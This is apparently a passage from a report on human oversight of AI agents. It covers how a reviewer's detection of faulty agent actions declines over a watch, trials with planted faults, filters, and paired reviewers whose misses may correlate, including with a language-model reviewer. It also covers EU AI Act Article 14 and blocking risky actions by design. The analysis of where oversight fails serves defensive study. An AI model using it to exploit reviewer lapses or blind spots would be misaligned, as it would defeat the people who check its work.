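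| Last half-hour, lapses | 65% | 81% | 21% | 4.1% | Breaks, or a question that requires reading the action |

If Dana's response criterion has risen, the supervisor should first decide whether her earlier criterion was better, given the consequences of false alarms. Letting her ask the agent for more evidence would make it easier for her to act on a doubt, since she would not have to stop the task.

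To address lapses of attention, the system could occasionally ask the reviewer, before accepting an approval, which record the action will change. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking similar questions when the stakes are high, such as what assumption an approval depends on.

A reviewer who catches few subtle faults from the first half-hour onwards has the same problem as many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, and breaks will not help her much. She may need training in what to test, or a log that shows what the automatic checks did not cover. The record of which files she opened helps distinguish faults she never had the evidence to see from faults she looked at and misjudged.

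To test the change, the supervisor could use the old and new designs on different days, chosen at random, until he has 72 watches of each. This would give him 144 subtle faults from the last half-hour under each design. One reviewer would need about 29 weeks and a team of six about five weeks, although the team's average might hide differences between its members. Choosing the days at random prevents a model update from favouring one design, because both would be in use before and after it.

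He should choose his measures before the trial and cover the whole watch with them, because a remedy could raise hits late in the watch by lowering them early on. As with Cara, fewer misses on obvious faults would suggest fewer lapses. If Dana rejects a larger share of subtle faults, lures and ordinary actions, the remedy has probably lowered her criterion, whatever it was meant to do.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring people with planted faults is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. They suggest that a missed planted fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss would be a poor trigger, because even at her best Dana misses one subtle fault in five. Having someone else check a sample of her ordinary approvals would show whether she has become good at finding only the planted faults.

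### Shorter watches and fewer items

An organisation that does not want to wait 14 weeks for a diagnosis could shorten the watches first. This should help whether the late misses come from a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or more lapses, because all three changes grow with time on watch. Dana could do four half-hours with other work in between. The agent's actions could wait in a queue until she returned, although its tasks would take longer. She would still make the mistakes that a fresh reviewer makes.

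Giving people fewer items to check may also make the job more bearable. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical errors or focus on borderline cases. The researchers recorded how participants felt about these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one caught.

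A filter can reduce the number of items to review, but it also hides some faults. Suppose 10,000 actions include 20 faulty ones, and software sends Dana 1,000 actions that include 18 of them. Without the filter, she would catch 13 faults at her late hit rate of 65 per cent. With it, she would catch about 12 at that rate, or 14 if she returned to 80 per cent. The filter therefore improves detection only if her hit rate rises above 72 per cent. That is plausible, because she has a tenth as much to read and the signal rate is nine times as high. Even without that improvement, she would save a great deal of time and miss only about one more fault.

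An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Conklin and colleagues propose a filter that passes on fewer minor alerts when a submarine's crew is busy, using information such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would record every alert it hid and regularly send some items for human review regardless of how the filter rated them. Nobody has tested whether these signs of a busy crew predict worse reviewing. Both safeguards are sensible for any filter, because without them nobody would learn what it misses.

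### A second reviewer

If two reviewers work independently and either can stop an action, a fault gets through only when both miss it. Late in her watch, Ann detected 65 per cent of signals with a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent (71 in 4,000). Two reviewers like her would together detect 88 per cent of signals (1 − 0.35² = 0.88), with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent. A single reviewer with Ann's d′ could reach 88 per cent only by accepting a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent. The second reviewer therefore adds information, which lowering the criterion cannot do. Adding the reviewer also doubles the reviewing time.

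Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers share the same habits. Suppose both rely on the agent's own tests, and 20 per cent of faults never show up in those tests. If each reviewer detects 65 per cent of all faults, each must detect about 81 per cent of the faults that do show up. Together they then find only 77 per cent of all faults, and no number of similar reviewers could find more than 80 per cent.

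More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same faults. When m is 0.35, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the pair's hit rate from 88 to 82 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 76 per cent. An organisation can estimate ρ by giving both reviewers the same planted faults. Training the reviewers differently, or having one run her own tests while the other reads the code, should reduce ρ. A language model used as the second reviewer might share blind spots with the agent, particularly if both come from the same developer.

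The reviewers also have to work as hard as they would alone. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. If two reviewers slackened and each detected only 41 per cent of faults, together they would do no better than one reviewer who detected 65 per cent. Neither reviewer should see the other's decision before making their own.

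Staggering two reviewers' watches, so that one is fresh when the other is tired, would add little. If each reviewer's hit rate falls from 80 per cent when fresh to 65 per cent when tired, and they work independently, the pair detects an average of 92 per cent of targets on the same schedule and 93 per cent on staggered ones.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Some measures are built into the system, and others are for the organisation that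 uses it to implement.

Under the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits and monitor it for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-trust in a system's output. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine how difficult this awareness requirement is to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

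These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. An agent is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself, so Article 14 may never apply to Dana's database.

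Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and does not expressly require anyone to measure detection. With some exceptions, it requires two people to separately verify an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. Either person can stop a wrong match, so the second can catch an error that the first misses, provided that they actually check separately.

An organisation might still need measurements to show that its oversight works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) interprets effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A list of training courses and stop buttons cannot demonstrate that effect. Langer and colleagues (2025) contrast such checklists with experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers count the errors the overseers detect. Experiments give better evidence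 but cost more, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues describe technical standards as still in development and warn that, without testable ones, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

Dana's trial would be one such experiment. An auditor should ask for her false-alarm rate as well as her hit rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every fault.

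### Whether oversight should depend on sustained watching

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, object to treating oversight as a search for errors after the fact. They argue that people fail at this when a system is highly reliable, because of complacency and the vigilance decrement. They want designers to decide which authority must stay with a person. For example, a designer could bar Dana's agent from deleting records and have her start every deletion herself. The agent could then make no faulty deletions for her to miss, although she could still make a mistake of her own.

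Where an organisation can block a dangerous action or make it reversible, it should usually do so before it studies why reviewers miss errors. An agent that cannot delete a record is safe in that respect whether the reviewer's problem is response bias, loss of sensitivity or lapses of attention. Diagnosing the problem may also take too long to be useful, because the model may be replaced before a 14-week trial ends and the results may not hold for the next one.

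Even without a long watch, people still need to detect faults. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects in tasks that took only minutes, and a person with the authority to decide can still rely on a plausible but wrong summary. The claim that people fail at sustained watching is also too broad, since mammogram readers showed no clear drop in detections in self-paced sessions of up to two hours.

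Diagnosis is therefore most useful for the decisions left to people after an organisation has blocked what it can, filtered the rest and shortened the watches. If Dana still misses too many faults, a second reviewer may be worth the cost, unless both would miss the same faults. The supervisor could find out within a few weeks by planting the same faults for both reviewers, at any point in the watch.
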